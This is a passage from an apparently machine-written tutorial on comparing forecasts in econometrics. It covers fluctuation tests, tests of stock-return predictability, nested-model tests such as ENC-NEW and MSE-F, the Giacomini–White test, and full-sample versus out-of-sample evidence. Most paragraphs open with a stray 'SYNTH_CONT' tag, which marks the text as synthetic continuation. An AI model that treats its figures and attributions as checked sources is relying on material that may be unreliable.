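for every possible stretch. The null hypothesis is that the forecasts are equally accurate in every period, and the test rejects it if the largest absolute value of F is too high. Because the researcher looks at many stretches, the critical value has to be higher than 1.96. It is about 3.0 at the 5 per cent level when m is 30 per cent of P. A plot of F against time with lines at ±3.0 then shows when each model was ahead.

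In the example with 120 forecasts, suppose the noise in d is independent with a variance of 1, and m = 36. Stretches within the first half have an average F of √36 × 0.5 = 3, so the largest value will probably exceed the threshold. This calculation uses the true variance of the noise, but if the researcher estimates the variance around the overall mean, the shift raises it to 1.25 and lowers the average F to 2.7. Adding autocovariances lowers F further. Breaks cause the same problem for the Diebold–Mariano test.

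Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a one-time reversal test, whose alternative hypothesis is that one model was always better or that the ranking changed only once. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) instead applies standard tests for structural change to the mean of d.

Demetrescu and colleagues developed a version of the fluctuation test for short episodes, such as recessions. They let m/P shrink to zero as the record grows, while Giacomini and Rossi hold it constant. The largest local average then follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the maximum of many random values, and the critical values have a simple formula.

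The short stretches also make the test less sensitive to estimation error. As with the Diebold–Mariano test, estimation error matters little when the test averages few forecasts relative to the estimation sample, and here each average covers only a few. The test can therefore compare models even when the forecasters do not disclose how they estimated them. In one simulation, the two models were equally good, but the estimation method made the errors sensitive to estimation noise. With R = P = 100 and a 5 per cent significance level, the new test wrongly rejected the null in 9.2 per cent of samples, the Diebold–Mariano test in 35.2 per cent, and the fluctuation test in 18.0 or 24.8 per cent, depending on m.

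When P was 300 and R was 50, the new test rejected a true null too often, in 18.9 per cent of samples. Its power was also modest. In a design where one predictor became useless late in a record of 400 forecasts, with R = 300, the new test detected the difference in 24.5 per cent of samples, compared with 12.8 per cent for the Diebold–Mariano test.

Changing variance can also mislead tests based on local averages, because a turbulent period produces large positive or negative averages of d. In simulations with a late rise in variance and R = P = 200, an unadjusted fluctuation test with short stretches rejected a true null in 60.1 per cent of samples. Demetrescu and colleagues first divide d by an estimate of its local standard deviation. With this adjustment, their own test rejected the true null in 7.6 per cent of samples. When they applied their tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters,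 they found that the survey outperformed autoregressions and no-change forecasts mainly in recessions and was about as accurate as them in calmer periods.

### Predicting stock returns

The debate over forecasting stock returns shows how much the evaluation period can matter. The target is the equity premium, which is the return on stocks in excess of a safe interest rate. As in Clark and West's stock-return example, the small model is a past average, and the large model adds a predictor such as the ratio of dividends to prices.

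Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, plotted the running total of d for each predictor. The line is higher at the end of a period than at the start if the predictor's model did better over that period, so one plot covers every starting date. A predictor whose line jumps in two or three years and then declines for thirty can have a good overall record despite not having been useful for decades.

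Welch and Goyal found roughly that pattern. According to Rossi's summary of their results, most models that had done well, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later forecast worse than the historical average.

Hansen and Timmermann's tests on monthly US returns from 1926 to 2010 show the same sensitivity. With the default spread (the gap between the yields on riskier and safer corporate bonds) as the predictor, p-values were mostly below 0.10 when the evaluation began between the early 1950s and early 1970s, but there was little evidence of predictability when it began after the mid-1970s. The smallest p-value was 0.034, which is not significant even at the 10 per cent level after correcting for the search over start dates.

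The dividend yield did better. Its smallest p-value was below 0.001, so it passed the corrected test. The evidence was strongest for starting dates near the beginning or the end of the range. But the dividend yield moves very slowly, and the theory behind the p-values assumes predictors with short memory, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies.

In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008), John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied to Welch and Goyal that no sensible investor would use some of the forecasts these regressions produce. They therefore set an estimated coefficient to zero if it had the opposite sign from the one theory predicts, and replaced any negative forecast of the premium with zero. With these restrictions, many predictors beat the historical average, but only by a small margin.

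The restrictions help by removing some estimation noise. In a short or turbulent window, a weak predictor can easily get a coefficient with the wrong sign, and setting it to zero returns the forecast to the historical average. But Campbell and Thompson chose the restrictions after researchers had seen how the unrestricted models performed, so the improvement is not entirely out of sample. The critical values for ENC-NEW and MSE-F also do not apply directly, since they assume unrestricted least squares.

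Campbell and Thompson also showed that a very small gain in accuracy can be valuable to an investor. They measured the gain as the proportional reduction in MSE, which they called the out-of-sample R². For an investor who trades off average return against variance, using the forecasts raises the average excess return by a fraction of roughly R²/S², where S is the Sharpe ratio (the average excess return divided by its standard deviation). If S is 0.1 per month and R² is 0.5 per cent, the increase is about 0.005/0.01, or one half. Part of the increase comes from taking more risk, and the calculation ignores trading costs. It also assumes that the gain in accuracy will continue, which Welch and Goyal doubted.

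Later data provide a better test, because researchers could not have used them to choose the predictors. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined the original predictors and 29 newer ones from 26 papers, with data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer predictors were no longer significant even in-sample. Of the rest, half performed poorly out of sample. A small number did reasonably well both in-sample and out of sample, so the results do not rule out predictability, but they suggest that much of the published evidence depended on the period each study used.

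## Does a rejection mean that the larger model will forecast better?

A rejection does not necessarily mean that the larger model will forecast better. ENC-NEW tests the population null, which is that the true coefficients on the extra predictors are zero. A forecaster choosing between the two models cares more about the finite-sample null, which is that the models are equally accurate when their coefficients are estimated. When an extra predictor is useful but weak, ENC-NEW can correctly reject the population null even though a forecaster who switches to the larger model loses accuracy.

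### The break-even point

With one extra predictor, estimating its coefficient adds about σ²/R to the MSE, as in the first section's example. To extend this to k2 predictors, let x be the vector of extra predictors, after removing whatever the small model's predictors explain, and let V be its covariance matrix. If the true coefficients are b, including x lowers the expected MSE by b′Vb. Estimating b from R observations leaves an error b̂ − b with a covariance matrix of about σ²V⁻¹/R, where σ² is the error variance. This adds x′(b̂ − b) to the forecast error, and its expected square is

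trace(V × σ²V⁻¹/R) = σ²k2/R

The large model therefore forecasts better only if b′Vb is greater than σ²k2/R.

With σ² = 1, k2 = 1 and R = 100, estimating the extra coefficient adds 0.01 to the expected squared forecast error, so a predictor has to explain about 1 per cent of the target's variance to improve the forecasts. This means its true coefficient must be more than one standard error from zero, using the standard error of an estimate from 100 observations.

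Suppose the predictor removes only 0.005. The small model then has an expected MSE of 1.005 and the large model 1.010. With rolling windows and 10,000 forecasts, ENC-NEW would average about 50, against a 10 per cent critical value of about 13. It would nearly always reject the population null, even though the large model forecasts less accurately.

The formula assumes one-step forecasts and a constant error variance. If either assumption fails and the larger model has one extra predictor, the mean squared error added by estimating its coefficient is multiplied by the same weight as the limit of ENC-NEW. In the earlier example of growth over four quarters, that weight was 3.5, so the predictor would have to reduce the mean squared error by 3.5σ²/R to offset this.

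Under the recursive scheme, estimating the extra coefficients adds less to the mean squared error as the sample grows. *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2009, the working version of an article published in 2015) shows that the average increase over the evaluation is σ²k2/R multiplied by ln(1 + π)/π. For R = P = 100 that is 0.0069, but the increase for a forecast made at the end of the sample is 0.005. A predictor whose information reduces the mean squared error by 0.006 therefore makes the forecasts slightly worse on average over the evaluation, but improves the next one. A forecaster deciding which model to use from now on should consider the increase at the end of the sample.

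### Treating estimation as part of the method

Giacomini and White test the finite-sample null by holding the length of the rolling window fixed while the number of forecasts P grows. The estimated coefficients therefore don't converge to their true values. The two forecasts differ even if the extra predictors are useless, so the loss differential d keeps a positive variance. This removes the degeneracy that affects nested models, so the same normal or chi-squared critical values apply to nested and non-nested models.

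The unconditional null hypothesis is that the expected value of d, the difference between the two forecasts' losses, averages zero over time. The conditional null is that this expected value is zero in every period, given everything known when the forecasts were made. If the conditional null is true, nobody can predict which forecast will be more accurate next time.

To test the conditional null, the researcher chooses a vector z of q variables known at the forecast date, such as a constant and the latest value of d. For one-step forecasts, the statistic is

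GW = P × Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄

Here Z̄ is the average of zₜdₜ₊₁, and Ω̂ is the average of dₜ₊₁²zₜzₜ′. Under the null hypothesis, GW has approximately a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. For forecasts h steps ahead, Ω̂ must also include autocovariances up to lag h−1.

Suppose there are 100 quarterly forecasts, 20 of them made in recessions that the forecaster could identify at the time. On average, d is 0.6 in recessions and −0.15 in other quarters, and the mean of d² is 1 in both. The overall mean of d is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is zero as well. If z contains a constant and a recession indicator, the formula gives

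GW = 20 × 0.6² + 80 × 0.15² = 9

The 5 per cent critical value with two degrees of freedom is 5.99, so the test rejects. Giacomini and White suggest using such a result to choose between the forecasts. The researcher regresses d on z and uses the large model whenever the predicted d is positive, which here happens only in recessions. That rule could easily fail, because the data include only 20 recession quarters.

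The test can detect only predictability related to z, so it can miss a real pattern if z leaves out an important variable. Adding irrelevant variables to z reduces the test's power.

### Can the conditional null be true?

Let f₁ and f₂ be the two forecasts. Under squared loss,

d = (y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂)

Both forecasts are known in advance, so if they differ, the expected value of d is zero only when the expected value of y is halfway between them. Giacomini and White derived this condition and used it to generate data for their simulations.

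Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, point out how restrictive this condition is. Estimated forecasts contain estimation errors, so if the condition held for inflation forecasts, for example, the true process for inflation would have to depend on the errors a particular forecaster made in estimating her models. The condition also fails whenever the expected value of y depends on data older than the estimation window, as it does in many standard time-series models.

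In the first version of their paper, Zhu and Timmermann concluded that the conditional null "cannot be valid" with rolling windows. That was too strong. In a later revision, they say that it fails in many situations and give examples where it holds. McCracken constructed another example in a 2020 working paper. The small model always predicts zero, the large model predicts the average of the last R values of y, and y depends on each of those values with a coefficient of 1/(2R). Expected y is then half the rolling average, which is midway between the two forecasts.

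McCracken considers such processes very unlikely in economic data. He also imagines inflation forecasts from three banks. If expected inflation is always midway between the first bank's forecast and the second's, it can't also be midway between the first's and the third's, unless the second and third banks always agree.

McCracken found that this test usually fails to reject its null hypothesis, even though that hypothesis is implausible. With 175 forecasts or fewer, power was generally well below 25 per cent when the researcher's window differed from the one built into the data. Failing to reject is therefore very weak evidence that relative accuracy is unpredictable.

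Zhu and Timmermann's condition suggests a different test, which checks whether the errors of the simple average (f₁ + f₂)/2 are predictable. They compared a constant with a four-lag autoregression, using ten-year rolling windows and US data from 1947 to 2022. With the average's previous error as z, the usual statistic was 1.45 for inflation and 0.24 for output growth, so the usual test did not reject. The new statistics were 4.56 and 2.27, both above the 5 per cent critical value of 1.96.

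The objection does not apply to weaker hypotheses about averages. In the recession example, the researcher can test whether the forecasts are equally accurate on average in recessions and on average in other quarters. Both hypotheses can be true even if expected y is not midway between the forecasts in every period. But Ω̂ then has to allow for autocorrelation even for one-step forecasts, because the formula above omits autocovariances on the assumption that the full conditional null is true.

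### Autocorrelation from rolling windows

Neighbouring rolling windows of length R share R − 1 observations, so an unusual observation affects the estimates for R periods. This can make d autocorrelated up to about lag R, even for one-step forecasts of an unpredictable series.

Zhu and Timmermann simulated a case where the forecasts are equally accurate on average but the conditional null is false. One forecast is a rolling average of 10 observations and the other is always zero. The table gives rejection rates at the 5 per cent level with 200 forecasts.

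| Skewness of the shocks | Without autocovariances | Diebold–Mariano with Bartlett weights | t-test on two block averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5.3% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Strong | 17.1% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Extreme | 45.0% | 37.5% | 8.7% |

The test can also reject too rarely. With long windows, the variance of the statistic without autocovariances approaches 2/3 instead of 1. Zhu and Timmermann's formula gives a limit of 1/2 because it omits part of a fourth moment. For mild skewness and a window of 30, the corrected formula predicts a rejection rate of 3.5 per cent, which matches their simulation with 20,000 forecasts, while the original predicts 2.0 per cent.

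The t-test in the last column divides the record into blocks, averages d within each, and treats the averages as independent observations. It needs no estimate of the long-run variance. With only two blocks, the 5 per cent critical value is 12.7, so the test has little power. With five blocks, the critical value falls to 2.78, but each block must be long relative to R.

Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-Normalized Tests for Multistep Conditional Predictive Ability*, also avoid estimating the long-run variance. For a single variable z, they calculate Z = zd in each period, subtract its mean, and follow the running total from the first forecast to the last. More persistent or more variable data make this total wander further. Their statistic is

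Q = P × Z̄² / (range of the running total / √P)²

The unknown long-run variance affects the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels and one set of critical values is enough. A matrix version handles several variables. In simulations, the tests largely corrected the excess rejections of standard methods, especially at long horizons, and kept good power.

Chen and Lai state the same conditional null as Giacomini and White, so Zhu and Timmermann's objection applies to it too. But their limit theory assumes only that Z has mean zero and that its dependence and extreme values are restricted, so the tests also suit the weaker hypotheses about averages. They still require a rolling window of bounded length and a record much longer than that window.

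### Fixed and recursive schemes

Giacomini and White also claimed that their test of equal average accuracy works under the fixed scheme, where the researcher estimates the coefficients only once. McCracken disproved this in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020) with a counterexample in which the statistic goes to plus or minus infinity even though the null hypothesis is true.

An example in McCracken's 2019 working paper shows why. The target is a constant μ plus independent noise with variance 1. The small model predicts zero, and the large model predicts the average of the first R observations. With R = 100 and μ = 0.1, omitting the constant and estimating it each add 0.01 to the expected squared error, so the forecasts are equally accurate on average across all possible estimation samples.

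The researcher, however, has only one estimation sample. Suppose its average is 0.15, which is 0.05 too high. The large model's expected squared error is then lower than the small model's by 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075 in every period. Since d has a standard deviation of about 0.3, the statistic is centred on 0.025 × √P, which is 0.25 for 100 forecasts and 2.5 for 10,000, and continues to grow with P.

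In this example d is covariance stationary, but its autocovariances never die out, which violates the short-memory condition missing from Diebold's version of the assumptions. The Diebold–Mariano test is still useful under the fixed scheme if the researcher wants to compare the two sets of coefficients already estimated. A rejection is then evidence that one set forecasts better, but not that the method that produced it is better in general.

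Giacomini and White's theory does not cover the recursive scheme, because the estimation sample grows without limit. In an example by Zhu and Timmermann with two equally accurate forecasts, the statistic without autocovariances has a non-normal limiting distribution. A nominal 5 per cent test rejects in 15.8 per cent of large samples if forecasting starts halfway through the data, and in 22.6 per cent if it starts after the first tenth.

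### A bootstrap for equal accuracy

Clark and McCracken developed a bootstrap for the finite-sample null that covers both recursive and rolling forecasts. It generates artificial data in which the extra predictors are exactly at the break-even point:

1. Estimate the large model by least squares, with the restriction that the extra predictors remove exactly as much MSE as estimating their coefficients adds. Save the fitted values.
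2. Estimate the large model again without the restriction, and save the residuals.
3. Randomize these residuals with the wild bootstrap described earlier, and add them to the fitted values to create an artificial target. The predictors keep their actual values. For forecasts several steps ahead, an extra step preserves the autocorrelation of the errors.
4. Repeat the forecasting exercise on several hundred such artificial samples, and take the critical value of MSE-F or MSE-T from the results.

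Clark and McCracken proved that this works in large samples when there is only one extra predictor, or when the forecasts are one step ahead and the error variance is constant.

They tested it on artificial data modelled on US inflation, with 40 to 120 quarters for the first estimate and 40 to 120 forecasts. These are the ranges of rejection rates for MSE-F at the 10 per cent level under the recursive scheme:

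| True situation | Critical values for the finite-sample null | Critical values for the population null |
|---|---|---|
| Extra predictors useless | 0.4–4.5% | 9.6–11.6% |
| Forecasts equally accurate | 8.3–14.9% | 22.5–46.3% |
| Large model more accurate | 42.8–82.1% | 57.0–93.4% |

The rejections in the middle row, at rates of 22.5 to 46.3 per cent, are correct rejections of the population null, because the predictors do have some predictive content. They are false alarms only if a researcher takes them as evidence that the large model forecasts better. In the same situation, the Clark–West test with bootstrap critical values rejected in 18.9 to 51.6 per cent of samples. Clark and McCracken did not simulate ENC-NEW here, but it uses the same quantity c as the Clark–West test and should behave similarly.

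They also tried MSE-T with standard normal critical values. For equally accurate one-step forecasts, the one-sided test rejected in 4.7 to 8.6 per cent of samples, somewhat less often than the nominal 10 per cent. The rejection rate was further from 10 per cent under the rolling scheme and when P was large relative to R, contrary to what Giacomini and White's theory suggests. The sample sizes common in macroeconomics may be too small for a theory in which P is far larger than R.

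### Reading the two tests together

A researcher can report ENC-NEW to test the population null and a Diebold–Mariano test for the finite-sample null. Normal critical values are reasonable for the Diebold–Mariano test with rolling windows and a long record, but the bootstrap is better for recursive forecasts.

If the large model has the lower MSE, c and therefore ENC-NEW must be positive, because MSE₁ − MSE₂ = 2c − m and m cannot be negative. But ENC-NEW can also be positive when the large model has the higher MSE.

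In this table, both tests are one-sided, so a Diebold–Mariano rejection favours the large model.

| ENC-NEW | Diebold–Mariano | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | The extra predictors have predictive content, and the large model forecast better even with estimated coefficients. This is the best case for using it. |
| Rejects | Does not reject | The extra predictors have content, but it may not cover the cost of estimation. Consider shrinkage or a combination of the forecasts. |
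| Does not reject | Rejects | This is unusual. The large model was more accurate, but the forecasts probably differ very little. Check the standard error and the critical values. |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | There is no clear evidence of content or of better forecasts. Keep the small model for now, but remember that both tests may have low power. |

The second row is common. The earlier studies of unemployment and inflation and of output growth both belong there.

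The result in the third row can occur because ENC-NEW depends on the size of the gap between the forecasts, while a t-statistic does not. Suppose R = P = 50, the large model's MSE is 1, c = 0.0126 and m = 0.002. The large model's advantage is 2c − m = 0.023, with a standard error of roughly 0.013, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is about 1.8 and the test rejects at the 5 per cent level. ENC-NEW is 50 × 0.0126 = 0.63, which is below the 10 per cent critical value.

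A two-sided Diebold–Mariano test may also reject in favour of the small model. If ENC-NEW rejects too, the extra predictors contain information but the large model uses it badly. If ENC-NEW does not reject, the small model is the better method, though the extra predictors may still contain some information that the test did not detect.

### Combining the forecasts

When only ENC-NEW rejects, the forecaster doesn't have to choose one model. The best weight on the large model is usually somewhere between zero and one, and even equal weights can work well. If the extra predictor removes an amount s from the MSE, equal weights beat the small model when s is greater than σ²/(3R), and they beat the large model when s is less than 3σ²/R. Here are the expected MSEs for σ² = 1, k2 = 1 and R = 100:

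| MSE removed by the predictor | Small model | Large model | Equal-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.002 | 1.010 | 1.003 |
| 0.005 | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.004 |
| 0.010 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 1.005 |
| 0.020 | 1.020 | 1.010 | 1.008 |
| 0.040 | 1.040 | 1.010 | 1.013 |

The average does best in the three middle rows, which include the break-even point.

Past forecasts rarely give a precise enough estimate of the best weight. In the second row, the best weight on the large model is one third. With 100 forecasts, the estimate c/m would have a standard error of about 0.8, so equal weights are a safer choice.

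Shrinkage pulls the estimated coefficients part of the way towards zero or some other prior value. If the small model always predicts zero and the large model predicts β̂x, averaging the two forecasts is the same as halving β̂. With many predictors, shrinkage is more flexible than a weighted average of the two forecasts because it can pull some coefficients further than others.

Giacomini and White's application gives some support for shrinkage. They forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes from 146 monthly US series, using Bayesian shrinkage, estimated factors, and a procedure that selects individual predictors. Shrinkage did best for real activity, while selecting predictors often did worse than a simple benchmark. For the price indexes, none of the three methods was distinguishable from an autoregression.

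## Is an out-of-sample test stronger evidence than a full-sample test?

A researcher can test whether unemployment helps predict inflation without producing any forecasts. She estimates the model that includes unemployment once, on all the data, and tests whether the coefficients on unemployment are zero. Many economists trust this full-sample test less than an out-of-sample comparison, because a model can fit past data well by accident. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee wrote in their advertising study that "a sound and natural approach" must rely mainly on out-of-sample performance.

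Inoue and Kilian's *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (working paper 2002, published 2004) disputes the view that out-of-sample tests are stronger evidence. The critical values of a full-sample test already allow for the fact that useless predictors always improve the in-sample fit. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejects a true null about 5 per cent of the time whether the model has one useless predictor or ten. The error rate rises when researchers try many models and report only the best one, a practice known as data mining. It can also rise without any dishonesty, for example if twenty researchers each try one predictor and journals publish only the significant results.

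### Diebold's case for using all the data

Diebold argues that economists who compare models should normally use the full sample. He admits that he and Mariano were partly responsible for the other practice, since they speculated about comparing models at the end of their 1995 article. For two nested linear models with normal errors, he recommends the standard F-test:

F = [(SSR₁ − SSR₂)/k2] / [SSR₂/(T − k)]

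Here SSR is a model's sum of squared residuals, T is the total number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in the large model. Diebold points out that no other test of the extra coefficients is more powerful in this setting. This is consistent with Clark and McCracken's simulations, in which the F-test detected real effects more often than ENC-NEW did.

For choosing among many models, Diebold recommends information criteria, which multiply the in-sample MSE by a penalty:

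AIC = e^(2k/T) × MSE

SIC = T^(k/T) × MSE

With 200 observations, an extra coefficient has to reduce the in-sample MSE by 1.0 per cent to improve the AIC and by 2.6 per cent to improve the SIC. The F-test at the 5 per cent level requires a reduction of about 1.9 per cent. All three therefore guard against overfitting without setting any data aside.

A researcher could instead choose the model with the lowest out-of-sample MSE. In large samples this method finds the true model if it is among the candidates, but so does the SIC, which is easier to calculate and uses all the data. Splitting the sample also lets the researcher search over the date of the first forecast.

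### What the recursive test subtracts

Hansen and Timmermann showed exactly how MSE-F is related to a full-sample test. A Wald statistic, W, measures how far a set of estimated coefficients is from zero relative to their sampling error. For one coefficient it is the square of the t-statistic. For one-step recursive forecasts with a constant error variance, in large samples,

MSE-F ≈ W(all observations) − W(first R observations) − k2 × ln(1 + π)

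This works because, under the recursive scheme, the large model reduces the squared error in period t by roughly the increase in the variation that the extra predictors explain, minus a penalty that averages σ²/t per extra coefficient. From period R + 1 onwards, the increases add up to the variation explained in the full sample minus the variation explained in the first R periods. The penalties add up to the last term.

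Suppose there are two extra predictors, R = P, and the full-sample W is 9, which has a p-value of 0.011. The out-of-sample result then depends on how much of that evidence came early:

| W, first half of the data | MSE-F | p-value of MSE-F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the predictors were already strongly related to the target in the first half, and MSE-F subtracts that evidence. There is no reason to subtract it if the true coefficients never change.

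The approximation is good in samples of ordinary size. Hansen and Timmermann simulated six designs with 200 observations, including some with changing variance or autocorrelated errors. The correlation between MSE-F and the Wald expression was between 0.93 and 0.98, even with as few as 34 forecasts. Most of the remaining difference came from estimating the error variance on different samples.

They also calculated how much power is lost by starting the evaluation later. The power of MSE-F depends on √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the data used for the first estimate. This factor falls by about 42 per cent, from 0.87 to 0.50, if the evaluation starts after 75 per cent of the sample instead of 25 per cent.

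Inoue and Kilian reached a similar conclusion by simulating the large-sample distributions of several tests. When there was no data mining, the full-sample tests were more powerful than the out-of-sample tests for every sample split and effect size they tried. A one-sided t-test had the largest advantage because it uses the sign that economic theory predicts for the coefficient. The common finding that a predictor is significant in-sample but not out-of-sample may therefore just reflect the lower power of out-of-sample tests.

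### Searching over models

Inoue and Kilian also argued that out-of-sample tests give no special protection against data mining. A researcher who has seen how a model would have forecast the last 20 years can try another predictor and test again. The remedy for either kind of test is to use critical values for the best result of the whole search. In their simulations with such critical values and two candidate predictors, the one-sided t-test was still always more powerful than the out-of-sample tests. The F-test was more powerful than the tests based on a single estimation sample, but sometimes more and sometimes less powerful than the recursive tests.

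In a comment on Diebold's 2015 article in the *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics*, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) used a simulation to defend the common belief that out-of-sample tests are stronger evidence. They generated an unpredictable target and a pool of unrelated predictors, then estimated every model with a given number of predictors from the pool. A model "succeeded" if it beat the true model by more than the 5 per cent critical value of a chi-squared distribution. In-sample, the chance of at least one success rose above 70 per cent with a pool of 25 predictors. Successes were much rarer out of sample, where they estimated the coefficients on separate data. For models with four predictors, the chance of at least one success reached 5 per cent only with a pool of 20 predictors, which gives 4,845 different models.

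An out-of-sample test offers protection against false findings because estimation error makes a useless model forecast worse than the true one. With one predictor per model, a useless predictor passes the test 5 per cent of the time in-sample and about 0.6 per cent out of sample. Searching through 25 such predictors raises the chance of at least one false finding to 72 per cent in-sample and 15 per cent out of sample.

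A stricter full-sample test can give the same protection against false findings and detect useful predictors more often. Testing each of 25 predictors on all the data at the 0.64 per cent level also gives a 15 per cent chance of at least one false finding. Suppose a useful predictor has an expected t-statistic of 3 in each half of the data. The strict full-sample test would detect it in 94 per cent of samples, compared with 76 per cent for estimating on one half and scoring on the other, as in Hansen and Timmermann's design. In practice, however, nobody knows how many models other researchers have tried, and therefore how strict the level should be.

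Hansen and Timmermann stress that the protection depends on using standard critical values. The Clark–West adjustment removes the penalty for estimation error, which largely removes the protection. ENC-NEW and MSE-F also largely remove it when used with their own tables. Each of these tests is designed to reject a true null about 5 per cent of the time, so a search through 25 unrelated predictors would again produce at least one false finding in roughly 70 per cent of cases. This largely reconciles the two papers, because Inoue and Kilian studied tests with the correct critical values for nested models.

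How the researcher chooses the model also matters. When Clark and McCracken used the AIC to choose the lags, ENC-NEW produced fewer false rejections than the full-sample test. The AIC selects models by in-sample fit, so the search affected the forecast errors less. Picking the model with the best forecasts would have removed that advantage.

Diebold's view shifted somewhat. In a 2013 blog post, he wrote that out-of-sample comparison loses a lot of power and "delivers no extra benefit" in the settings that Hansen and Timmermann's equivalence result covers. That December, after a visit from Hansen, Diebold described the finding that split-sample comparisons are harder to trick as "potentially a very big deal". In his published article, he concedes that the finding may hold in finite samples.

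### When the relationship changes

A full-sample test can find predictive content that no longer exists. Clark and McCracken (2002), in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, simulated 200 observations in which a predictor was useful in only one half of the sample. The first recursive estimate used 167 observations, leaving 33 forecasts. These are the rejection rates at the 5 per cent level:

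| When the predictor was useful | Full-sample test | MSE-F | ENC-NEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 observations | 95.7% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| Last 100 observations | 95.5% | 96.0% | 97.1% |

The full-sample test cannot distinguish the two cases, but MSE-F can. If the effect ends at observation 100, later data pull the estimated coefficient toward zero, so W is lower at observation 200 than at observation 167. By the Wald formula, MSE-F then tends to be negative.

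ENC-NEW is less reliable for this purpose. It rejected the null hypothesis in a third of samples even though the effect had ended long before the first forecast. In a simpler example, Clark and McCracken showed that the rejection rate approaches one half as the sample grows.

They conclude that out-of-sample tests are effective at showing whether a predictor still works at the end of the sample. Their simulations suggest that the evaluation period must start late for this to hold. When the forecasts started after observation 67 and the effect ended at observation 150, 50 periods before the end of the sample, MSE-F still rejected in 86.2 per cent of samples because the early gains outweighed the later losses.

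Clark and McCracken found a real example in US data from 1954 to 2000, where the gap between long and short interest rates helped predict output growth. The full-sample test strongly rejected the population null. The out-of-sample tests also rejected it for forecasts from 1971 to 1985, but none rejected it for 1986 to 2000. The estimated coefficient on the gap was 2.04 (standard error 0.40) up to the second quarter of 1984 and 0.35 (standard error 0.24) afterwards.

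Low power probably does not explain the second result. When Clark and McCracken simulated the same model with a constant coefficient, MSE-F rejected the null in 74.5 per cent of samples for the first period and 79.7 per cent for the second. But they dated the change with a full-sample break test, so a researcher who suspects a break does not have to rely on forecasts to find it.

Inoue and Kilian point out that a break in a predictor's effect cannot cause a false rejection of the hypothesis that the effect was always zero, because a coefficient that is always zero has no break. In the interest-rate example, the full-sample test correctly showed that the gap had predictive content at some point, but a forecaster in 2000 would have been wrong to assume that it still had as much.

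Inoue and Kilian also describe a case where a full-sample test has no power. If a coefficient is −c in the first half of the sample and c in the second, the full-sample estimate is close to zero. They suggest that an out-of-sample test might detect the effect. Recursive MSE-F would not, because it subtracts a positive W from a full-sample W near zero. Rolling windows would work better, since they eventually drop the data from before the change. Inoue and Kilian consider such an exact reversal unrealistic.

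### Which test answers which question

Diebold's argument about power applies to the population null, so a researcher interested only in that hypothesis should start with the full sample. Other questions require forecasts:

| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Are the extra coefficients zero? | Full-sample F-test or Wald test |
| Which of many models fits best after allowing for its size? | AIC or SIC |
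| Has the predictor's effect changed? | Full-sample test for breaks |
| Would the large model have forecast better with estimated coefficients? | Diebold–Mariano test with rolling windows, or a bootstrap for the finite-sample null |
| When was the large model more accurate? | Running total of d, or a fluctuation test |
| Which of two forecasts from unknown models is more accurate? | Diebold–Mariano test |

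The full-sample test cannot answer the fourth question because it does not compare the predictor's benefit with the forecast error added by estimating its coefficient. The forecasts in the last row, like the survey and bond-market forecasts of inflation, have no equation to test.

Diebold describes the study of particular historical episodes as perhaps the most notable remaining use of out-of-sample model comparisons. He cites Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, who used such comparisons to argue that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions.

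Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both full-sample and out-of-sample results, and disagreement between the two sets of results can be informative. They warn that good out-of-sample results are more likely to be spurious if the in-sample results are poor. For example, with two extra predictors and R = P, a full-sample W of 4 has a p-value of 0.14. If W is 0.5 in the first half, the out-of-sample MSE-F is 2.1, with a p-value of 0.04. Either the predictors became useful only recently or the later data happened to favour them, and a test for a break may help to tell which.

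The opposite disagreement, where only the full-sample test rejects, is more common. It can result from low power, estimation error or an effect that has ended. Plotting the coefficient estimated over successive windows can help identify the cause. If the coefficient is stable, the predictor probably has predictive content, and shrinkage may make it usable in forecasts. If the coefficient has fallen to near zero, the full-sample result mostly reflects the earlier part of the sample.

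## What can produce a forecast gain without predictive content?

A predictor can pass both full-sample and out-of-sample tests and still be useless to a forecaster. The tests assume that the data, the small model and the evaluation match the problem a forecaster would have faced. If they don't, the way the researcher built the comparison can give the large model a lower MSE or push ENC-NEW above its critical value. We call this a mechanical gain. More data of the same kind does not remove it, and often makes it more statistically significant.

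### Averaged data

Many published prices are averages over a month or a quarter. Suppose copper costs 100 in January and February and 110 from March onwards. Its average is 103.3 in the first quarter and 110 in the second, so the average rises by 6.5 per cent even though the price has not changed since March.

Changes in averages are therefore autocorrelated even if the underlying price is a random walk. With m prices in each period, the correlation between one change and the next is

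(m² − 1) / (4m² + 2)

This is 0.21 for quarterly averages of three monthly prices, and close to 0.25 for averages of daily prices.

Averaging can also make one series appear to predict another. Suppose we record the Chilean peso's exchange rate at the end of each quarter but average copper prices over the quarter. If both rise in March, the peso's whole rise is in its first-quarter change, but most of the rise in the average copper price comes in the second quarter, so the peso seems to lead copper. If the daily changes in the two series have a correlation of 0.5 and neither leads the other, the exchange rate's change over one quarter has a correlation of 0.31 with the next quarter's change in the average copper price. With a lag of the average price added to both models, the exchange rate still lowers the expected MSE by about 6 per cent at the true parameter values.

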